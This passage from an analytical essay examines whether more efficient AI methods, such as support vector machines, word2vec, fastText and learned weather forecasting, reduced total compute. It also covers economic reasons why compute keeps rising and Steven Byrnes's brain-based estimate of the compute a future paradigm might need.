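Each s is a support vector, and its y is +1 or −1 depending on its class. K measures how similar the support vector is to the new input, and training sets the weights α and the constant b. To read handwritten digits, researchers train ten of these machines, one per digit, and pick the digit with the highest score.

*Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, compared such a machine with several neural networks at Bell Laboratories in the mid-1990s. The researchers trained on 60,000 digits and tested on 10,000. All the times are for the same type of workstation, so they are a fair guide to compute. LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 are convolutional networks.

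| Method | Error | Training | Time to read a digit | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.4% | half a day | 0.001 seconds | 0.016 MB |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 10 days | 2 seconds | 11 MB |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 days | 0.03 seconds | 0.07 MB |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 days | 0.04 seconds | 0.24 MB |

The support vector machine matched LeNet 4's accuracy with about 30% less training time, but took 67 times as long to classify each digit. The extra 1.97 seconds or so per digit cancelled out the four days saved in training after about 175,000 digits. The comparison is unlikely to be biased against the support vector machine, because the team included two of its inventors, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik.

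A support vector machine is slow at recognizing digits because it has to compare each new digit with every support vector. In *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, Burges and Scholkopf trained ten machines with a total of 19,523 support vectors. At 784 pixels each, they needed about 15 million multiplications per digit, close to the paper's own figure of 14 million. LeNet 4 needed about 260,000. Burges and Scholkopf then built a more accurate version and approximated it with 890 artificial vectors, which reduced the count to about 650,000 multiplications and gave an error rate of 1.1%. LeNet 5 still made fewer errors with about 350,000 multiplications, and Burges and Scholkopf wrote that their machines were "not in this league yet". Finding the artificial vectors also took a great deal of computing.

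Support vector machines did better when data were scarce. Cortes and Vapnik, in *Support-Vector Networks*, used 7,300 digits from the US Postal Service and got 4.3% of the test digits wrong, against 5.1% for the earlier network LeNet 1. Their machines also trained faster, but they took more arithmetic to recognize each digit. With 165 support vectors per machine and 256 pixels per image, ten machines need about 420,000 multiplications per digit, compared with about 100,000 for LeNet 1.

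The gap widened with more data. When Cortes and Vapnik moved to the set of 60,000 digits, the average number of support vectors rose from 165 to about 1,800, whereas the arithmetic in a network of fixed size doesn't depend on how many examples it was trained on. Training also scales badly, because in its basic form it uses a table with an entry for every pair of examples. That table would have 53 million entries for the postal digits, 3.6 billion for the larger set and over a trillion for the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet.

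Low compute use therefore doesn't explain much of the method's success, at least if we count only the compute needed to train the machine once and use it. Cortes and Vapnik mention training speed only briefly. They recommend the method because it is accurate, lets users control how closely the machine fits its training data, and can be adapted to new problems by changing the kernel function K. LeCun and colleagues were impressed that it did so well without any knowledge of geometry. It would have done equally well with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way.

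The support vector machine may have saved compute during development, though. LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 came out of experiments with different designs, and each full training run took weeks. Cortes and Vapnik had two weeks for the benchmark, enough to build only one type of classifier, which matched LeNet 4. Training a support vector machine also has a single best solution, so users don't need to repeat it from different starting points. Nobody recorded the compute that either group spent on trial runs, so the size of any saving is unknown.

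Shallow methods led in much of machine learning for about 15 years, until AlexNet's success in 2012, when neural networks returned with far more compute. LeCun and colleagues had expected something like this, writing that a network as complex as LeNet 5 would have taken months to train five years earlier and that the advantage of networks would grow with the amount of data.

### Word2vec

Word2vec learns word vectors, the lists of numbers that Bengio and colleagues' language model had already used to represent words. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, saw that the vectors didn't need the whole network. They counted the parameters that each design uses per training word:

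earlier network: N × D + N × D × H + H × log₂V

word2vec, averaging version: N × D + D × log₂V

N is the number of surrounding words, D the length of each vector, H the number of units in the hidden layer and V the size of the vocabulary. (The logarithm comes from arranging the vocabulary as a tree, so that the program makes about 20 yes-or-no choices instead of scoring a million words. Without the tree, the last term of the earlier network would be H × V.)

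The earlier network uses about 511,000 parameters per training word if it takes 10 surrounding words as input, represents each as a vector of 100 numbers, and has 500 hidden units and a vocabulary of a million words. Nearly all of those parameters connect the word vectors to the hidden layer. Word2vec drops that layer and uses about 3,000 parameters per training word, or 170 times fewer.

Mikolov and colleagues trained each model on 6 billion words of news and tested its word vectors with about 19,500 analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" should give a result close to the vector for "Rome".

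| Model | Numbers per word | Processor-days | Analogies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier neural network | 100 | 2,520 | 50.8% |
| Word2vec, averaging version | 1,000 | 280 | 63.7% |
| Word2vec, skip-gram version | 1,000 | about 310 | 65.6% |

The skip-gram version uses each word to predict its neighbours, rather than using the neighbours to predict the word. Both versions outperformed the earlier network using between a ninth and an eighth of its processor time, even though their vectors were ten times as long. The processor counts are estimates, because the machines were also doing other work.

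On a single processor the difference was larger. A recurrent network took about eight weeks to learn from 320 million words and got 24.6% of the analogies right. The averaging version learned from 783 million words in about a third of a day and got 33.6% right. It scored higher with roughly 190 times less processor time, though it had more than twice as much text.

The analogy test may favour word2vec, since the team that developed word2vec also wrote the test, and the test's simple arithmetic suits a simple model. On another test, choosing the missing word in a sentence, the skip-gram version of word2vec got 48.0% right, while recurrent networks had reached 55.4%. Combining the two gave 58.9%, a record at the time. Word2vec therefore needed less compute to learn word vectors, but it couldn't do everything the earlier networks could.

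The comparison also depends on which method counts as the incumbent. Word2vec needed less compute than competing neural methods, but many language systems of the time, such as n-gram models, used no word vectors, and adding word2vec to one of them increased the compute it used.

Its developers soon used the compute it saved to train on more text. Their follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), replaced the tree with a simpler task, telling a real neighbouring word from a few random ones, and skipped many occurrences of common words such as "the". These two changes cut training on a billion words from 41 minutes to 14 and raised accuracy from 47% to 60%. The developers also trained a model on about 33 billion words in a day, whereas well-known earlier models had taken from a week to two months on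 far less text. On a test with phrases, that model scored 72%, compared with 66% for one trained on 6 billion words.

Word2vec and similar methods led for about five years. They give each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about money or a river. From 2018, transformer networks such as BERT, which compute a new vector for each word in each sentence, replaced them in much language research. Compute rose steeply again. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter, the skip-gram model in the table took roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to train. The large version of the original Transformer, from 2017, took nearly a thousand times as much.

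### FastText

FastText applies the same idea to sorting whole texts, for example into positive and negative reviews. It averages the vectors of the words and word pairs in a text and feeds the result to a linear classifier. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) compares it with two deep convolutional networks that read text letter by letter. The training times are for one pass over the data, using the largest version of each network.

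| Task | FastText | Character network | Very deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 92.5%, 1 second | 87.2%, 3 hours | 91.3%, 51 minutes |
| Yahoo question topics | 72.3%, 5 seconds | 71.2%, 1 day | 73.4%, 2 hours |
| Amazon reviews, star rating | 60.2%, 9 seconds | 59.5%, 5 days | 63.0%, 7 hours |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 94.6%, 10 seconds | 94.5%, 5 days | 95.7%, 7 hours |

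FastText ran on a CPU and the networks ran on a GPU, so the gap in operations is probably even wider than the gap in time. Joulin and colleagues acknowledge that newer software could have made the character network ten times faster. Even then, fastText would have been thousands of times faster, with equal or better accuracy.

But fastText didn't displace deep networks, because they were not the established method for this job in 2016. Linear classifiers that counted words and short phrases already got 92.4% of the news topics right, more than either network. FastText improved on these classifiers and kept the linear approach competitive until transformer models arrived about two years later. The very deep network already led by 1.1 and 2.8 points on the largest sets of reviews, but it took thousands of times as much computing time.

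### Weather forecasting

Weather services have traditionally forecast by simulation. They divide the atmosphere into a grid, estimate its current state and use the laws of physics to calculate how each part will change over the next few minutes. They repeat the calculation until they reach the day they want. A learned system replaces the physics with a network trained on past weather to predict the state several hours ahead.

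*GraphCast* (2022) describes one such network, which produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. It beat the most accurate single-forecast simulations on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading simulations, then built its own learned system, AIFS, and made it operational in February 2025. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS beats the centre's simulation on most variables and most forecast lengths. ECMWF develops both systems, so it has little reason to exaggerate the difference. But AIFS is trained to minimise squared error, which favours cautious forecasts close to the average of the likely outcomes, and such forecasts also do well on many standard scores.

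*Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that AIFS forecasts are about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional ones. Part of the difference comes from AIFS's coarser grid. It is similar to GraphCast's, whose points are about 28 km apart at the equator, while *MAUSAM* (2025) gives a spacing of 9 km for ECMWF's most detailed simulation. A 9 km grid has about ten times as many points and needs time steps about a third as long, so a simulation takes roughly 30 times as much arithmetic at 9 km as at 28 km. However, the coarser simulation would be less accurate, so it wouldn't be an equal replacement for AIFS.

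The learned systems also depend on simulation for their training data. AIFS first trained on the weather from 1979 to 2018 in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physics-based model. ECMWF's standard set of 50 simulated 15-day forecasts covers 750 days, so simulating the roughly 14,600 days of the training period once is like running that set about 20 times. Fitting the simulation to the observations takes repeated runs. If this multiplied the work by 100, the total would equal 2,000 sets, or less than three years of forecasting at two sets a day.

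Counting all of that as part of AIFS's compute would delay the saving but not cancel it, and ERA5 has many other uses. Estimating the starting point, however, takes compute for every new forecast. *AIFS* (2024) explains that learned systems rely on simulation-based methods to estimate the current state of the atmosphere from observations. Suppose this estimate takes 500 units of compute, a simulated forecast takes 1,000 and a learned forecast takes 1. Switching to the learned forecast then reduces the total from 1,500 units to 501, which is about a threefold saving overall, compared with a thousandfold saving on the forecast step alone.

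ECMWF hasn't made even that saving, because it runs AIFS alongside the simulation. "Beyond Resolution" still describes the simulation as the operational backbone of European forecasting. Learned forecasting uses less compute than the simulation but has not yet displaced it.

ECMWF is already using the lower-energy forecasts to do more. In July 2025 it began running a set of 51 AIFS forecasts to show the range of possible weather. If the thousandfold energy saving holds for each forecast, all 51 use about a twentieth of the energy of one conventional forecast. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) extends the system to sea ice, the surface ocean and waves, and reports wave-height errors about 10% lower than those of the centre's physics-based wave model.

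### Components and paradigms

Word2vec is the only unqualified example among the candidates of a method that displaced another while using less compute, and it changed just one part of a language system. It is still a small neural network that learns from examples, and developers had to add a classifier, a translator or some other program to use its vectors. They could adopt it easily because they could replace the word vectors and leave the rest of the system alone.

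Support vector machines were complete classifiers, but they belong to the statistical paradigm. They stayed ahead of deep networks for a long time while data and compute were scarce, which is better described as an older paradigm keeping its lead than as a new paradigm replacing an old one.

Learned weather forecasting comes closest to replacing an older paradigm with one that uses less compute. Numerical simulation isn't usually called AI, but like an expert system it relies on knowledge that people wrote down, in this case the equations of physics. Deep learning learns from examples instead, and produces similar or better forecasts with far less compute per forecast. To complete the change, a weather service would have to retire its simulation, and for that it would need a learned system that can also estimate the current state of the atmosphere directly from observations.

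## Why does total compute rise even when the new method is more efficient?

Total compute has usually kept rising even when a new method needs less of it for the same work, for four likely reasons. Efficiency can make further spending more worthwhile, and hardware keeps getting cheaper. Researchers also favour methods that suit their chips and improve with more compute, and some improvements help only at large scale. The first two reasons would probably apply to a new paradigm too. Chips built for today's methods might instead hold it back, and the fourth reason would apply only if its advantage grew with scale.

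### When efficiency raises spending

Suppose the value of an AI system grows as its compute to the power s, with s between 0 and 1, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. A method that is g times as efficient makes C units of compute do the work of gC. If a unit costs one dollar and A is a constant, the developer earns

profit = A(gC)^s − C.

Profit is highest when one more dollar of compute adds exactly one dollar of value. That happens at

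C = (sA)^(1/(1−s)) × g^(s/(1−s)),

so the efficiency gain multiplies the best level of spending by g^(s/(1−s)). The table shows the effect of a tenfold gain, along with two cases in which value doesn't follow a power of compute.

| How value depends on compute | What doubling the compute adds | Best spending after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.5 | 41% more value | 10 times as much |
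| Power of 0.3 | 23% more value | about 2.7 times as much |
| Logarithm | The same amount each time | Unchanged |
| Fixed target | Nothing, once the system reaches it | A tenth as much |

With a power of 0.5, the developer spends ten times as much and each dollar is ten times as effective, so the new system is equivalent to one built by the old method with 100 times the compute.

Scaling laws relate compute to prediction error rather than to money, so they can't be used alone to work out how much value extra compute adds. If customers paid in proportion to each fall in error, value would approach a ceiling. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, a tenfold gain in efficiency would then cut the most profitable level of spending on compute by about 19%. Spending rises only if customers value small reductions in error much more than this assumes.

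The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Epoch AI argued that this would increase demand for AI chips, though many commentators expected demand to fall. It gave two reasons. A better method improves the results a developer can expect from its largest training run, which makes a larger run more attractive. Businesses also shift more of their spending to AI when it gets cheaper, because it replaces other things they pay for, above all human labour.

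The main evidence that efficiency raises spending on AI compute is that this spending grew more than a thousandfold during the deep learning period, while methods rapidly became more efficient. This rules out the idea that efficiency always reduces spending. It doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have put in as much money without the efficiency gains.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given pre-training performance falls to about a third each year. A dollar also buys 1.5 times as many operations each year, so the same spending achieves about 4.5 times as much. Training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year, and s would have to be about 0.45 for efficiency alone to explain that.

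### When demand runs out

People often compare this effect with the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Epoch AI warns against relying on the comparison. Most modern studies find that using energy more efficiently lowers total consumption, though the effect differs between markets. Better fuel economy in cars tends to save fuel, while using water more efficiently has often raised consumption.

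Epoch AI also makes an exception for products whose value has saturated. In computing, for example, the price of an operation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and computing's share of GDP rose to about 1% by 2000. The share had fallen to about 0.6% by the time Epoch AI wrote, possibly because people already had the devices they wanted and a second phone adds little to the first. If nearly everyone had a good enough language model, halving the compute it needs would mostly reduce total compute.

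*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because they can always use more compute to search further or check their answers. But for total compute to rise, customers also have to be willing to pay for the better answers.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines token sales through Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models. Programmers mostly bought models close to the frontier, but people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Models that had led the field in 2023 became about 1,000 times cheaper, yet the average price paid per token hardly changed, which suggests many customers moved to better models instead of keeping the savings.

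The study also estimated the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly customers respond to price, at just above 1. At an elasticity of 1, a small price cut raises sales by the same percentage and leaves spending unchanged. At 1.1, a method that cut the compute and price of each token tenfold would raise sales about 12.6-fold, so total compute would grow by only 26%. In the spending model, an elasticity of 1.1 corresponds to an s of about 0.09, far below the 0.45 that the growth in training costs seems to require.

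The two figures measure different things. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day price differences between companies selling the same model. Some of the extra sales at lower prices must have come from customers switching sellers, so total demand probably responds less to price. But a few days is too short for anyone to build a new product around cheaper tokens, so the long-run response could be much larger.

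*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a company that chooses the size of its LLM and the amount of training text to maximise profit. Each customer buys only if the LLM is good enough for their purposes. Under these assumptions, current growth in training spending makes sense only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

Even then, the theory allows a wide range of outcomes. It implies that a tenfold improvement in operations per dollar could raise the best training budget by at most roughly 40 times. If training is the main cost, the simpler formula above gives only a twofold rise for the same customers.

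Hao and Merrill reach the opposite result for a company that has run out of training text. A larger model wouldn't help without more text, so the company runs the same number of operations and spends less as hardware gets cheaper. A method that learned more from each example would change this by making a larger model worth training.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that companies put all the savings from more efficient methods into training smarter models and stop only when they run out of money. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes the passage. Amodei knows how one such company makes these decisions, though he has an interest in persuading investors that the spending is worthwhile.

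These arguments don't depend on the method being a deep network. A new paradigm would create the same incentive to spend as long as extra compute made its products much more valuable.

### Cheaper hardware on a steady budget

Compute can also grow without anyone spending more, when computing gets cheaper. In 1960, Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks, warned that adding connections soon made a network too much for an ordinary computer to handle. Researchers dropped much of this work later in the decade because they lacked computing power.

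Over the following decades, hardware improved about 50,000-fold by one measure, and Thompson and colleagues report that the compute used by neural networks grew in proportion. The price of an operation fell about as fast as chips improved, so the cost of running the networks stayed roughly constant.

This ended when researchers moved deep learning to GPUs, with AlexNet's victory in 2012 as the turning point. From then until 2019, the compute used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year, or ten-million-fold in total, according to Thompson and colleagues. Sevilla and colleagues found a slower rate, but even that would give about a 27,000-fold increase, far more than the speed-up from GPUs. Much of the increase came from using more chips for longer.

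| Image recogniser | Chips | Training time | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 GPUs | 5 to 6 days | about 11 |
| ResNeXt-101, 2017 | 8 GPUs | more than 10 days | more than 80 |
| NoisyStudent, 2019 | about 1,000 TPUs | 6 days | about 6,000 |

Falling compute prices explain most of the growth in training compute before 2012 but only part of it since. NoisyStudent used about 550 times as many chip-days as AlexNet, and its chips were faster. At recent rates, cheaper operations account for about a quarter of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

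If hardware kept getting cheaper, a new paradigm could use more compute each year even on a flat budget. Suppose a developer adopts a method that is ten times as efficient, cuts its compute budget to a tenth and never raises it again. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations every year, the developer will be running as many operations as it did before the switch after about six years.

### Methods that suit the chips

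A method that needs fewer operations can still take more chip time to run. Suppose one method needs 100 units of compute and keeps a chip 50% busy, while another needs only 20 units but keeps it 5% busy. The first takes 200 units of chip time and the second takes 400, so researchers will choose the first, even though it uses five times as many operations.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it isn't better than its rivals. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for years, as neural networks did before GPUs. Since then, the hardware has put n-gram models and networks with built-in symmetry at a disadvantage.

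Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to try anything unusual. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to transformers. If designers keep adapting chips to them, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts with a rough version of a whole passage and improves it step by step. In the example above, a new chip that doubled the speed of only the first method would widen that method's lead from twofold to fourfold.

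These are examples rather than measurements, and researchers can often adapt a method to the hardware, as they did with the newer recurrent networks. But the hardware lottery still helps explain why winning methods tend to use a lot of compute. A method that suits a GPU can usually run on thousands of them, so its developers can easily make it larger.

A similar selection happens after a method becomes popular. Suppose researchers invent ten methods that use little compute, and only two keep improving when given more. Ten years later, those two lead the field with huge models, and few people remember the other eight. Someone looking back would conclude that successful methods need enormous amounts of compute, although all ten used little at first.

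Word2vec and fastText partly fit this pattern, since both needed little compute at first and later lost users to transformers. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody keeps a record of all the methods researchers dropped.

Existing chips could help or hinder a new paradigm. If it ran well on GPUs, developers could scale it up immediately with the hardware they already have, but a paradigm that needed a different kind of chip might lose to existing methods even if it used fewer operations.

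### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent improvements to language models, which help by a similar factor at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt performance until the model is large. If the most important improvements are compute-dependent, labs need a lot of compute both to find them and to benefit from them.

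They tested five improvements on nanoGPT, a small version of GPT-2, with about 50 million or 110 million parameters. They expected three to be compute-independent:

- layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range
- rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between words
- FlashAttention, which reorganises the attention calculation to move less data.

They expected the other two, multi-query attention and sparse attention, to be compute-dependent. The first saves memory by sharing keys and values between parallel attention calculations, and the second compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. They trained every model for 50,000 steps and measured the gain as the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given error, divided by the number the modified model needed.

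| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

On the smaller model, the first three changes together gave a gain of almost 3.5, while the other two slowed learning. On the larger model, those two did only slightly worse than no change. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that they would help at greater scale.

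The evidence for this division is weak. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and 50,000 steps is about a twelfth of what the full-sized model needs to finish training. Counting steps also leaves out any arithmetic that sparse attention saves within each step.

The results for the larger model also contradict each other. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower error than the unmodified model within the same 50,000 steps (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542). By the study's definition, their gains should be at least 1, but the published gains are 0.93 and 0.96. If the error figures are correct, both changes already helped at 110 million parameters, which would fit the theory better than the published gains do.

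The study also relies on published results for its most important example, the transformer, which it classes as compute-dependent. But the first transformers beat translation systems that used much more compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found a clear advantage over LSTMs even in small networks. That advantage may grow with scale, but researchers could see it without an enormous training run.

Josephson, a co-author of the nanoGPT study, reports a related objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that laboratories can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced GPUs, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. If so, finding new methods takes a lot of compute even without frontier training runs, and these experiments add to total compute.

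Efficiency gains that grow with compute also strengthen the incentive to spend. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods brought perhaps a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. They extrapolate a gain in the thousands for 2023 budgets. Under their scaling exponents, if value grew as an LSTM's compute to the power 0.3, it would grow as a transformer's compute to the power 0.4, so the return on each extra dollar would fall more slowly.

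A new paradigm would have this effect only if its advantage also grew with scale. If it gave everyone the same tenfold saving, a small laboratory could discover it and benefit proportionally as much as a large one.

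## Who expects the next paradigm to need far less compute, and on what grounds?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the most specific claim. He expects a brain-like learning algorithm to reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train 2022's language models. He bases this on the human brain, but estimates of how much the brain computes differ by a factor of 10,000. Other critics of language models mostly argue that these models lack some ability, which implies little about how much compute a successor would need. Very small networks have done well on visual puzzles, but they use far more compute than their size suggests.

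### The argument from the cortex

Byrnes begins *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by pointing out that people, unlike AI, can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other kind of mind. He expects that language models will never be able to do this, but doesn't defend this premise.

Byrnes argues that the brain shows some algorithm can produce intelligence with far less compute. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as roughly one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and repeats the same small unit about 100 million times. The design has to fit in the genome and changed little after humans and chimpanzees separated, yet it was enough for humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found, and that developers of language models make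 up for its absence with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. He compares this with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train; a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. He thinks the new paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says nobody knows.

Byrnes cites as a precedent the different scaling curves that Kaplan and colleagues found for LSTMs and transformers. But Gundlach and colleagues measured only about an eightfold gap between the two, far smaller than the change he expects.

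### How much does the brain compute?

Byrnes worked out his estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). It starts from a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Nerve cells send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, through connections called synapses, so a simple estimate is

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike.

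Carlsmith allows for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Multiplying the low ends gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ends gives 10¹⁷.

Byrnes chooses values near the bottom. He thinks the higher synapse count comes from an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding. He also counts one FLOP per spike, because one model of how a nerve cell combines its inputs amounts to little more than ANDs and ORs. His estimate is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ he gives for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card.

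Byrnes thinks even this figure is too high, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating nerve cells. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful software copy of the 1990 Super Nintendo games console run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Looser copies had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs, which are 120 times slower. On these grounds, Byrnes would divide the figure for the brain by perhaps 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that number.

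For training, he notes that a newborn needs 20 years of brain activity to become a competent engineer. Each training figure in the table is an estimate of the brain's speed multiplied by 20 years, or about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds.

| Estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP in 20 years | Compared with GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's ranges | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | about 1/3,200 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | about 1/320 |
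| High end of Carlsmith's ranges | 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | about 3 times as much |
| Median forecast on Metaculus in 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ | about 9 times as much |

The 108 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, estimated the compute needed to run a human-level system five years after the first one appears. They also considered a less demanding kind of AI than Byrnes has in mind. Even so, the range is wide enough to include both a saving of more than a thousandfold and an increase.

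Byrnes's thousandfold saving corresponds to a brain that performs about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, a third of his upper bound. But a card that performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second would need almost eight years to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP. He says training on a single card might take many months, which would require around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks.

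A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a gaming GPU reaches 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ operations per second only when it multiplies dense matrices. The brain's operations are sparse, since few synapses carry a spike at any moment. If a GPU ran sparse operations at only 1% of its peak rate, matching the brain would take 100 GPUs instead of one.

The card also has to store all of the system's knowledge. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which fits in the 16 gigabytes of memory he assumes for the card. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes because of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The new limit exceeds the card's memory, but he kept his conclusion. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs a byte, the total is 100 terabytes. Jacob Cannell argues that training would take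 about 1,000 cards, mainly for their memory. Byrnes lowered his confidence slightly in response, and put the chance at 75% that one gaming PC from 2023 could run such a system.

The weakest step in the argument is going from the compute needed to run a system to the compute needed to train it. Open Philanthropy points out that hardware able to run an AI system isn't enough to train it, because training means running the system many times. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, played about 5 million games of Go in training. Training a person takes about 20 times as much compute as their brain uses in a year of work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky puts the ratio of training compute to a year of running compute at several hundred million, a figure Byrnes thinks he extrapolated from language models. At a ratio of 300 million, a system that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 10³⁰ FLOP to train, roughly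 50,000 times as much as GPT-4.

Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference and attributes it to different algorithms. He mentions, and only partly accepts, the explanation that a human-sized brain would benefit from millions of years of learning, but early humans died long before that. Whatever the reason, people learn in 20 years, so a low ratio is possible. A brain-like algorithm would have to reproduce that fast learning as well as the brain's low running compute.

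### Replies to Byrnes

Estimates based on the compute a brain uses in one lifetime leave out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce the newborn's brain. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* asked why the estimate shouldn't lie between the lifetime figure and evolution's total. Another replied that evolution is extremely inefficient, so its total is a poor guide to what engineers would need.

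The genome limits how much evolution could have passed on. One reader puts the part that codes for the brain at about a megabyte, far too little to store what an adult knows. Byrnes thinks that part holds mostly settings and a layout that a small team could find by trial and error. But finding a short description can still take an enormous search, just as guessing a long password does. So Byrnes could be right that the training run will need far less compute and still underestimate the compute needed to invent the method.

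Some readers expect the first versions to be inefficient. Evolution improves a design through small steps that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of several separate ideas. Researchers who had found only some of these ideas could use more compute to make up for the missing ones. One reader therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. On that view, the new paradigm would use a lot of compute at adoption, even though its same-result compute would eventually be low.

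Byrnes replies that a brain-like system would do nothing impressive until it was almost complete. Another reader supports him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it through cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The comparison is reasonable if researchers learn the design by studying brains, but less so if they get there by improving existing AI. Byrnes also says that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. This is close to his critics' scenario, and he lists it as the most likely way for him to be badly wrong about the compute needed to run such a system.

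Readers also questioned whether the cortex uses an undiscovered algorithm at all. One cited Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and thinks machine learning has already revealed much of how the cortex works. The same reader noted that several alternatives, including the newer recurrent networks, match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another answered that the alternatives may share a limit because they all belong to the same general approach. A third thought the cortex and transformers do similar work, and that language models mainly lack the functions of the brain regions beneath the cortex. If so, the next advance might be an addition to language models, and it would still require the compute those models need.

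The brain is good evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't physically require a data centre the size of a small town. It is much weaker evidence that the next paradigm will need far less compute, because the next method to succeed may not be the one the brain uses.

### What Chollet, LeCun and Sutskever want

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 to test whether AI systems can solve unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows two or three coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder one from 2025.

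ARC Prize, the organisation that runs competitions on these puzzles, argued that AI systems grew between 2020 and early 2024 without becoming more general. That doesn't establish how much compute a better method would need, but the competition offers some evidence. According to ARC Prize (2024), the top score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest. A second leaderboard allowed large language models and 1,000 times the compute, yet progress on it was about the same. For these puzzles at that time, better ideas helped about as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. But the comparison doesn't show how well the contest's winning methods would have done with 1,000 times more compute.

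Chollet favours program synthesis, in which the computer searches for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. Such a program takes almost no compute to run, but finding it can take a lot, because the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. DENDRAL faced a similar problem with the number of possible molecules, and used chemists' rules to narrow the search.

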